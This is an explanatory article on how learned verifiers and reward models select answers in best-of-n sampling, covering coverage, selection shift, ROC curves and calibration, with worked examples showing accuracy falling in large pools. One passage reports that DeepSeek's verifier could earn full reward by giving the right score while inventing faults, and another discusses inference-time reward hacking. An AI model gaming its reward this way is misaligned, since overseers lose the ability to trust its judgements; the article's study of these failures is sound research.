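# How accurately learned verifiers rank the top candidates in very large sample pools

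## How a learned verifier chooses one answer from many

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model, called the generator, answers the same question n times. These answers are the candidates, and together they form the pool for that question. A second model, called a learned verifier, scores each candidate, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Developers train the verifier to estimate how likely a candidate is to be correct, or how good it is. If they train it on human preferences, they usually call it a reward model. When a reward model selects from a pool, the same questions apply to it as to any other verifier.

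AI companies use this method to get better results than a model achieves in one try. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the computation of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. DeepSeek used a similar method for olympiad proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started each hard problem with a pool of 64 proofs and ran the verifier 64 times on each proof.

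### From the question to the returned answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a number $z_i$ to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns those numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a hundred attempts would all produce the same answer. Above zero, it sometimes picks a less likely token, so the attempts in the pool differ.

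The verifier then scores each candidate alongside the question, without access to an answer key. The software returns the candidate with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within the pool affects the choice, so a verifier whose scores were all half as large as they should be would lead to the same answer.

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is simpler than using a verifier and needs no second model. But it cannot return a correct answer that appears once among many wrong ones, and it makes little sense for proofs or programs, where attempts rarely match word for word. Researchers train verifiers because a verifier can, in principle, pick out the one correct candidate in a thousand.

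### What the different verifiers learn from

An outcome verifier gives one score to a whole solution. It is trained on solutions labeled right or wrong, usually by comparing the final answer with an answer key.

A process verifier scores each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark the individual steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3 the product falls to about 0.25, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. Human step labels are expensive. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the common substitute, which relies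 on the final answer instead: a step is labeled correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of tries.

Pairwise reward models learn from comparisons and come in two designs. The older one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the canonical implementation, trains on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. The model learns to assign scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the two responses so that the probability of preferring the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. After training, it scores single responses, like an outcome verifier. The pairs can also be based on correctness instead of human preference. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) paired correct with incorrect solutions to the same problem.

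The other design reads two candidates side by side and names the better one. PairJudge, a trained model of this kind described in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), picks mathematical solutions by knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 matches for n candidates. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that scores given in isolation lack a common scale and run too high for plausible wrong solutions. When their models compared their own solutions in pairs, accuracy was up to 10% higher than when they scored them one at a time. Guan and Du also got good results by prompting models, without extra training, to compare outputs from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. But those pools held eight candidates, and Singh and colleagues mostly used eight or sixteen. A knockout among 1,024 candidates has ten rounds, so a lone correct candidate that wins each match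 independently with probability 0.9 wins the tournament only about 35% of the time.

Finally, some verifiers write out a judgement before they score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained theirs on written checks of solutions, each ending in "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. In one example, a word problem asks how much someone saves by replacing a 60-dollar cable package with three streaming services. One service costs 10 dollars, and the other two cost 10 dollars each, less 20% for bundling them. The candidate solution treated 10 dollars as the price of both bundled services, so it priced the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gave the saving as 42 dollars instead of 34. An ordinary outcome verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015.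 The gap was smaller for a wrong piece of algebra, which the ordinary verifier scored 0.827 and the other scored 0.438, only slightly below 0.5.

DeepSeek's verifier, a more recent model of this kind, writes an analysis of a proof and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on proofs that mathematicians had scored, with a reward of one minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians'. The verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while inventing faults, so they trained another model to check the analyses. That model's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

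### The recipe of Cobbe and colleagues

Most later work on outcome verifiers starts from a procedure that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues developed at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The models are old now, but the procedure is simple enough to follow in full, and Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome verifiers in much the same way.

The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe and colleagues built for the study. It has about 7,500 grade-school word problems for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of arithmetic to solve. The generator and the verifier were both GPT-3 models with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters.

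1. Fine-tune the generator on the training problems for two epochs, that is, two passes through the data.
2. Draw 100 solutions from it for each training problem, at temperature 0.7. This makes roughly 750,000 solutions.
3. Label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
4. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions for one epoch.

At test time the generator writes 100 new solutions to each problem, the verifier ranks them, and the system returns the first.

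The generator was trained for only two epochs to keep the solutions in the pool varied. With more epochs, its accuracy on a single try kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell because its attempts had become too alike. The verifier started as a copy of the generator and, by default, predicted the solution's correctness after every token. A version that predicted only at the end learned faster at first but soon began to overfit.

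On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. With small training sets the verifier did not help, which OpenAI attributes to the verifier memorising the final answers to the training problems. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse cues to tell one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such cues were evidently enough for pools of 100, though accuracy began to fall once the pools grew beyond 400.

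The labels in step 3 count a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even by flawed reasoning, so the verifier learns to score some flawed solutions highly. For *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues read 105 Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions to GSM8K problems, all graded as correct. The reasoning was sound in 96 and flawed in six, and the other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. None of the six came from problems that the model solved more than three-quarters of the time. This fits the idea that lucky answers are concentrated on problems where sound solutions are rare, but six cases are too few to establish it.

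Even a modest rate of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning seems to make a verifier somewhat worse at selection. Lightman and colleagues trained outcome verifiers on identical sets of solutions and varied only the source of the labels. Labels from a large process verifier, which could catch bad reasoning behind a right answer, produced noticeably better selection than labels based on the final answer. Such solutions also make verifiers harder to evaluate. Cobbe and colleagues show one that their verifier scored low, which counts as an error under the answer key even though the verifier was right to reject the reasoning.

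### Coverage is the ceiling

No verifier can return a correct answer that the generator never wrote. Coverage is the share of problems for which the pool holds at least one correct candidate, and it sets an upper limit on the accuracy of best-of-n. Take four problems with a pool of 100 for each:

| Problem | Correct candidates in the pool | Candidate with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | correct |
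| B | 9 | correct |
| C | 1 | wrong |
| D | 0 | wrong |

Coverage is 75% because three of the four problems have at least one correct candidate. Accuracy is 50% because the verifier ranks a correct candidate first on only two. A better verifier could raise accuracy to 75% by ranking a correct candidate first on problem C, but no verifier could do so on D, where every candidate is wrong. In general, accuracy is coverage multiplied by the verifier's success rate on problems with at least one correct candidate. That success rate is two-thirds here.

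A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, which raises the highest accuracy a verifier can reach by choosing from it. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. For s = 1%, that is 63% with 100 candidates and over 99.99% with 1,000. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that using a benchmark's average s in this formula overestimates coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, because problems differ in difficulty. Two problems with success rates of 0 and 2% also average 1%, yet their expected coverage with 100 candidates each is about 43%. Measured coverage can still grow substantially with pool size. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9%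 with 100 candidates per problem to 98.44% with 10,000.

Enlarging the pool does not change the proportion of correct candidates. At s = 1%, a pool of 1,000 holds about ten correct solutions and 990 wrong ones, and the verifier has to rank at least one of the ten above all 990.

The 990 are no problem for an exact check. In the formal language Lean, a program called the proof checker tests every step of a proof and rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks. Ten thousand failed attempts therefore waste only computing time, and Brown and colleagues could count every gain in coverage on their Lean problems as a gain in problems solved. Few subjects have such a check. Software tests come fairly close, but they examine only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. They can also reject a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests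 rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. A learned verifier is even less exact because its score is an estimate, and each wrong candidate in the pool adds another chance that the estimate will be too high.

A formula that Hosseini and colleagues use to measure best-of-k shows how few of the scores end up mattering. They draw N candidates for a problem and sort them by verifier score from the top down. The candidate in position i, counting from one, wins a pool of k only if the pool contains it and none of the candidates above it. Over all possible pools of k drawn from the N, the share that it wins is

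$$w_i = \binom{N-i}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

This share is the candidate's weight, and the weights of the correct candidates add up to the average accuracy of best-of-k. For k = 1 every candidate has equal weight, so the result is the generator's own accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 candidates and reported best-of-64. At those settings the top candidate carries half of the total weight, the second about a quarter, and the first five together 97%. Shuffling the other 123 at random would change the result by less than three percentage points. Training, by contrast, weighted every sample equally, and most samples would never rank near the top of a large pool, which leaves open how accurately the verifier ranks the few candidates likely to be chosen.

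## Why large pools select candidates that were rare in training

A verifier can be given unfamiliar candidates even when the generator stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on 100 solutions to each of several thousand problems, then uses it to rank 3,200 solutions to a new problem, sampled from the same model at the same temperature as the training solutions. The verifier returns only the highest-scoring solution, and solutions that score so high were rare in the training data. This difference between ordinary samples and the samples that best-of-n selects is called selection shift.

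Generator shift is a separate problem that arises when a verifier trained on one model's outputs ranks another's. A developer can remove it by training the verifier on outputs from the model it will rank. Selection shift would remain, and it grows with the pool. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a reward model can be accurate on a generator's typical outputs and still be inaccurate on the typical outputs of best-of-n.

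### How high the winner ranks

The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Give each sample a rank u, the share of the generator's samples for that problem that score below it. A rank of 0.5 is the median, and at 0.999 only one sample in a thousand scores higher. Now draw n independent samples and assume no ties. The winner ranks below u only if all n samples do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

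$$f(u) = n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

An ordinary sample has density 1 at every rank, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the factor by which selection makes a given rank more or less common. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states the result in this form as a lemma. With n = 100, the factor is 100 at the very top, falls to 1 at a rank of about 0.955, and is around $10^{-28}$ at the median. With n = 3,200, it falls to 1 at a rank of 0.9975.

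The chance that the highest-scoring candidate in a pool of $n$ comes from the top 0.1% of the score distribution is $1-0.999^n$. This is 9.5% for a pool of 100 and 95.9% for a pool of 3,200. In the training data, one sample in a thousand scores that high.

Researchers often summarise the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Exponentiating gives a typical factor of about 37 at n = 100 and 1,180 at n = 3,200.

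These formulas do not depend on the verifier's quality. Good and bad verifiers select winners from the same ranks and differ only in which candidates they place there.

### A verifier that errs once in a thousand samples

Suppose a generator solves a problem in 30% of its samples. Its verifier correctly ranks another 69.9% of samples, all wrong, below every correct solution. The remaining 0.1% are a kind of wrong solution that the verifier scores above everything else.

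Best-of-n returns a correct answer when the pool contains none of the high-scoring errors and at least one correct solution. The chance of no high-scoring errors is $0.999^n$. That includes the pools made up entirely of low-scoring wrong solutions, which have probability $0.699^n$ and must come off:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.999^n - 0.699^n$$

| Pool size n | Chance of a correct candidate in the pool | Chance of a high-scoring error in the pool | Best-of-n accuracy |
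|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.1% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 0.4% | 75.7% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 98.1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 95.9% | 4.1% |

Accuracy peaks at 16 samples. By then the pool almost always contains a correct solution, so further samples mostly add chances of an incorrect solution scoring highly. After that, accuracy halves with roughly every 693 additional samples. At 3,200 samples, the system is far less accurate than a single sample from the generator.

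Ordinary tests would give no hint of this. The verifier misjudges one sample in 1,000, and given one random correct solution and one random wrong one, it prefers the correct one 99.86% of the time. (That figure is also the area under its ROC curve, a common summary of how well scores separate right from wrong.)

The example is close to a general limit. No candidate can be more than n times as common among winners as among ordinary samples, and Sriraman and Block use this to show that a reward model's average error in comparing responses can grow at most n-fold under best-of-n. With errors on 0.1% of samples and a pool of 100, the limit is 10%, and high-scoring errors win 9.5% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for squared error. If a reward model has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary samples, its mistakes lower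 best-of-n's true reward by at most about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. The paper also constructs cases where the loss is that large, up to logarithmic factors, by placing the mistakes on responses that the generator rarely produces. These worst-case results show that a small average error guarantees little in a large pool, but they don't show how often real verifiers behave so badly.

A real verifier would also have correct solutions among its top scores. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that covers this. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest, let $R_b$ be the share of samples in bin b or below, and let $c_b$ be the share of correct samples within bin b. Then

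$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_b \left(R_b^{\,n} - R_{b-1}^{\,n}\right) c_b$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the winner comes from bin b. In the worked example, only the middle of the three bins contains correct solutions, so the sum reduces to $0.999^n - 0.699^n$. As n grows, the winner becomes more likely to come from the top bin, so accuracy approaches the share of correct samples in that bin, which is zero in the example. If that share were 90%, accuracy would approach 90% instead.

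*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Its theorem allows true quality at most one turning point as n grows, so quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. That fits the example, but it can't hold for every arrangement of scores. If one sample in a million were a correct solution that outscored the errors, accuracy would drop to about 1% at 10,000 samples and climb back above 99% at 10 million.

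### Why training leaves such errors in place

Training gives no extra weight to the mistakes that do the most damage in large pools, because the objective doesn't account for which samples would win. Cobbe and colleagues minimised the squared difference between the verifier's score and the label, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If 0.1% of samples are wrong solutions with scores near 1, fixing every one of them lowers the average loss by about 0.001. Suppose the verifier gives 0.8 to the correct solutions and 0.2 to the other wrong ones. It already ranks these samples perfectly, yet they contribute about 0.04 to the loss. Reducing that contribution by 2.5% lowers the loss as much as fixing all the high-scoring errors, but doesn't improve best-of-n selection.

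Logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong solution scored 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, about ten times that of one scored 0.5. Cobbe and colleagues tried this loss too, and it made a negligible difference. Logarithmic loss also can't penalise errors that are absent from the training data.

Mistakes in the labels make the rare errors even harder to learn. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, rule-based answer checkers for mathematics accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers, though nearly everything they accept is correct. In *TinyV* (2025), a widely used checker rejected 226,000 responses, 38.5% of which two language models both classified as correct. These errors often occurred because the answer included ordinary words.

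If the training set in the worked example has 750,000 samples, the size that Cobbe and colleagues used, about 225,000 of them are correct. At those rates, a checker rejects 7% to 14% of the correct samples, or between 15,750 and 31,500. There are only 750 high-scoring errors, so the mislabelled solutions outnumber them by at least 20 to one. Both groups look right but are labelled incorrect, so a verifier that learned to give such solutions low scores would mostly be learning the checker's mistakes.

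Grade-school math problems have plain numerical answers, so a checker should reject fewer correct solutions. Still, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 1.7% of their problems were faulty or ambiguous. At 100 samples per problem, that comes to 12,750 solutions with doubtful labels, 17 times the number of high-scoring errors.

Labels can also mark wrong answers as correct, which teaches the verifier to score errors highly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two ways of grading 500 answers to competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Even a perfect check of the final answer lets flawed reasoning through. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used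 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through unsound steps. GPT-5's reasoning was also unsound in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The questions were chosen as hard cases, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems.

Random labelling errors may do less harm than consistent ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that accepts any answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. More data from that checker would not average out the mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites experiments in which systematic false acceptances made reinforcement learning collapse, while random ones did not. Those experiments trained generators, but a verifier fitted to consistently wrong labels should learn the error in much the same way.

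Finally, a verifier can do well on ordinary samples without following the reasoning. Most wrong solutions are wrong in obvious ways, and the coarse cues that Cobbe and colleagues suspected their verifiers of using would catch them. Their appendix includes a wrong solution that such cues would miss. In the problem, a boy has 28 dollars, buys 6 toy cars at 2 dollars each and 5 teddy bears at 1 dollar each, and then gets another 10 dollars from his mother, which leaves him with 21 dollars. The solution that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked first correctly added up the toys to 17 dollars and mentioned the extra 10, but then subtracted 17 from 28 and gave 11. Every calculation in it is correct and it refers to every amount in the question, so a reader will notice the mistake only by checking whether the 10 dollars entered the final sum.

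Cobbe and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the decline they saw beyond 400 samples. They suggested that the risk of finding a solution that fools the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of searching further.

### Errors that many problems share and errors peculiar to one

An error can be rare on average because it appears in a small share of samples for every problem or in a large share for a few problems. How much training can help differs considerably between the two cases.

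Leaving out an amount that appears late in the question, as in the toy problem, is a mistake that a generator could make on thousands of problems. If 0.1% of all samples contain this mistake, a training set of 750,000 samples has about 750 examples of it. They carry little weight in the loss, and some may be mislabeled, but a developer who noticed the pattern could collect more.

Suppose one question is easy to misread, and 0.1% of sampled solutions reach a plausible wrong answer because of the misreading. If the question is new, the training set has no examples of this error. Even if the question is in the training set, 100 samples would have only a 9.5% chance of including the error. A test pool of 3,200 would have a 95.9% chance, with about three copies on average. Drawing more samples from the training questions won't help with this kind of error, but adding more questions might, if they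 lead the verifier to check the reasoning itself.

The effect of pool size on accuracy also depends on how errors are spread across problems. The worked example has a 0.1% rate of high-scoring errors on every problem. If one problem in ten instead had a 1% rate and the others had none, the average would still be 0.1%, and the verifier would have the same error rate on a random sample of solutions. With 100 candidates, accuracy would be 93.7%, compared with 90.5% in the worked example. With 3,200, it would be 90%, compared with 4.1%, because the verifier would fail almost every time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. The average error rate on ordinary samples therefore does not determine how much accuracy falls in a large pool.

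Many models seem to accept some of the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in a set of judgements on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. The judges were general models, not specially trained verifiers, but that much agreement would be very unlikely if their errors were independent. A second verifier may therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

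### Overconfidence on moderately unfamiliar responses

High-scoring errors would be easier to manage if the verifier became less confident on unfamiliar responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project did so, using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. They measured the model's confidence as the probability its scores implied for the summary it scored higher.

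A model is well calibrated if choices made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, LeVine and colleagues sorted the choices into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. This average is the expected calibration error. They then made the text less familiar by machine-translating it from English into French, Spanish and German. The figures for translated text are averages over the three languages.

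| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did much more damage than unfamiliar prompts. This matters for best-of-n, which selects among responses to the same prompt.

Translation gives only one degree of unfamiliarity, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could gradually raise. When they altered a moderate share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they altered many more, confidence also dropped, and calibration became better than on unaltered text. Results on the translated summaries resembled those on text with about 15% of its words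 altered.

The winners of a large pool are probably closer to the moderate case, since they are fluent, on topic and written by the familiar generator. This is only an analogy, because the study involved no best-of-n selection. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes resemble real shifts, and they note that the human preferences may no longer apply to badly damaged text. They also tested only one model, from 2023, which was already poorly calibrated on ordinary English.

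Later work on mathematics also finds overconfidence. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested process verifiers on partial solutions by having the generator finish each one many times and comparing how often it reached a correct answer with the verifier's score. The scores were mostly too high. For the main verifier, the calibration error on MATH500 ranged from 0.10 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator to 0.28 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator. On the harder AIME competition, it reached 0.51 with one of the stronger generators. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) still described process verifiers as often poorly calibrated.

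*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a 26-billion-parameter reward model on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it and used it to train a small Qwen model. On 25,600 answers that the Qwen model produced during training, the reward model's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model. So calibration can hold up reasonably well when the generator changes. It held up less well on problems that the Qwen model mostly failed, where the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the reward model.

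A verifier can be well calibrated on average and still select wrong solutions, because only the order of the scores determines which candidate wins. Suppose the verifier in the worked example gives the low-ranked wrong solutions scores near 0, the correct solutions scores near 1, and the top-ranked wrong solutions slightly higher scores than the correct ones. Its calibration error is then about 0.001, far lower than any reported in these studies, but its accuracy with 3,200 candidates is still 4.1%.

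## How errors among the highest scores limit accuracy

A verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well its scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones at every cutoff. The curve depends only on the order of the scores. The beginning of the curve covers only the highest scores, and it determines how accurate best-of-n becomes in a very large pool.

### Reading a ROC curve

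Take ten candidates for one problem, five of them correct, and sort them by score. Then accept every candidate at or above a threshold, and lower the threshold past one candidate at a time:

| Score | Candidate | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | wrong | 0% | 20% |
| 0.93 | correct | 20% | 20% |
| 0.90 | correct | 40% | 20% |
| 0.84 | correct | 60% | 20% |
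| 0.71 | wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 0.66 | correct | 80% | 40% |
| 0.42 | wrong | 80% | 60% |
| 0.35 | correct | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 80% |
| 0.08 | wrong | 100% | 100% |

The curve plots the share of correct candidates accepted, T, against the share of wrong candidates accepted, F. It begins at the bottom left, where the threshold is too high for any candidate to pass, and ends at the top right, where all of them pass. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up for each correct candidate accepted and right for each wrong one. A perfect verifier's curve goes straight up and then across, while random scores give roughly a diagonal. This curve first moves right because a wrong candidate has the highest score.

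In the table, the correct candidate outscores the wrong one in 17 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area under the curve is 0.68. For a pool of two, nothing else about the verifier matters. Write π for the generator's accuracy on the problem. Both candidates are correct with probability π², and exactly one is correct with probability 2π(1 − π), in which case the verifier picks it with a probability equal to the area:

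$$\text{accuracy of best-of-2} = \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\cdot\text{area}$$

If the generator produces these ten candidates equally often, best-of-2 is correct 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a single sample. A pool of ten samples contains the wrong candidate that scored 0.97 about 65% of the time, so accuracy drops to 34%. Accuracy approaches zero as the pool grows, although the area under the ROC curve is still 0.68.

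### The limit for very large pools

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what the curve for a single problem implies about larger pools. The easiest place to start is rejection sampling, in which the generator writes candidates one at a time and the system returns the first that reaches a fixed threshold. Of all the generator's samples, a share πT are correct and pass, and a share (1 − π)F are wrong and pass. By Bayes' rule, the returned answer is correct with probability

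$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

and the system needs $1/(\pi T + (1-\pi)F)$ samples on average to find it. Raising the threshold makes both T and F smaller, so the search takes longer. Close to the origin the curve is almost a straight line with slope T′(0), which means that T is about T′(0) × F. Substituting this makes F cancel:

$$\text{limit} = \frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

The slope T′(0) is how many times more likely a correct candidate is than a wrong one to receive one of the very highest scores. The verifier multiplies the generator's odds of being correct by this slope. With π = 0.2, the generator's odds are 1 to 4, and a slope of 20 raises them to 5 to 1, or 83% accuracy. A slope of 2 gives 33%, and a slope of 0.5 gives 11%, which is worse than the 20% from returning a single sample without a verifier. Reaching 99% would take a slope of 396.

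Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, but its winning score rises as the pool grows, with much the same effect. Dorner and colleagues give its accuracy exactly:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(1-\pi)\,n\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{\,n-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F)+\pi\,(1-T(F))$$

Best-of-n fails when a wrong candidate scores higher than the other n − 1. Any of the n candidates could be the top scorer, which gives the factor n, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. For a wrong candidate, the share F of wrong candidates that score above it is uniform on [0, 1], and ψ(F) is the probability that another sample scores below it. When n is large, $\psi(F)^{n-1}$ is negligible unless F is tiny. For small F, ψ(F) is about $1 - F(1-\pi+\pi T'(0))$, so n times the integral of $\psi(F)^{n-1}$ over F approaches $1/(1-\pi+\pi T'(0))$. Substituting this into the formula gives the same limit as rejection sampling.

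The two methods differ in accuracy before they reach the limit. If the curve is concave (it never gets steeper from left to right), rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. However, its number of samples can't be fixed in advance, and it is hard to run in parallel. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio for rejection sampling in a different way, expressing the verifier's quality as T − F.

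### Ties, and curves that bend the wrong way

The limit formula assumes that the curve leaves the origin with a definite slope. But some curves start partway up the left edge, because some correct candidates outscore every wrong one. Accuracy then approaches 100%, since a large enough pool will contain one of those candidates.

A verifier that gives only whole numbers from 0 to 10 produces many ties, so its scores give a few points instead of a smooth curve. Dorner and colleagues join these points with straight lines, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random and doesn't change the accuracy of best-of-n. The slope at the origin is then the fraction of correct candidates that get the top score divided by the fraction of wrong candidates that get it. As n grows, accuracy approaches the proportion of top-scoring candidates that are correct, which matches Iyengar's binned formula.

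A pass-or-fail check is the extreme case, with only two scores. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues that resampling until a solution passes its unit tests can't overcome false passes, because more attempts don't lower the chance that a passing solution is wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that failing some correct answers only slows progress, and that more samples fully compensate. That is exactly true only if no wrong answers pass. Suppose 20% of answers are correct (π = 0.2) and 5% of wrong answers pass. Accuracy then levels off at 83% if every correct answer passes, but at 71% if only half do, however many samples are drawn.

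Whether accuracy can fall as the pool grows depends on whether the verifier's ROC curve is concave. If it is, a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, and Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy then never decreases with n. A concave curve that runs from corner to corner also has a slope of at least 1 at the origin, so best-of-n can't be less accurate than a single sample. Accuracy can decline only if correct candidates make up a smaller share of some high-scoring range than of a range below it.

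Real reward models seem to produce such ranges fairly often. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong responses were often more spread out, and in some settings accuracy did not rise steadily with n.

Accuracy can fall as the pool grows just because wrong solutions' scores are more spread out than those of correct solutions. Suppose the scores of correct solutions follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong solutions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A correct solution beats a wrong one 81% of the time. But 2.3% of each group score above 4, so a candidate that passes this threshold is no more likely to be correct than one picked at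 random. Only 0.13% of correct solutions score above 5, compared with 0.62% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, about 5% of the candidates above 5 are correct. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates would give a correct answer 30% of the time on this problem, but choosing the top scorer from a large enough pool would almost never give one.

### Small pools do not predict large ones

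Three hypothetical verifiers, A, B and C, each have an area under the curve of 0.69 on a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time. A and B only pass or fail a candidate. A passes 40% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones, a slope of 20. B passes 76% of correct candidates and 38% of wrong ones, a slope of 2. C has three possible scores. It gives the highest score to 0.1% of correct candidates and 0.2% of wrong ones, a slope of 0.5, and gives one of the top two scores to 60% of correct candidates and 22% of wrong ones.

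| Pool size | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 36.5% | 31.2% | 33.3% |
| 16 | 69.4% | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 33.3% | 35.8% |
| 3,200 | 83.3% | 33.3% | 11.2% |

With two candidates, no experiment could distinguish the verifiers. With 16, C looks better than B, and it is still slightly ahead with 100. C's accuracy falls below that of a single sample only in much larger pools.

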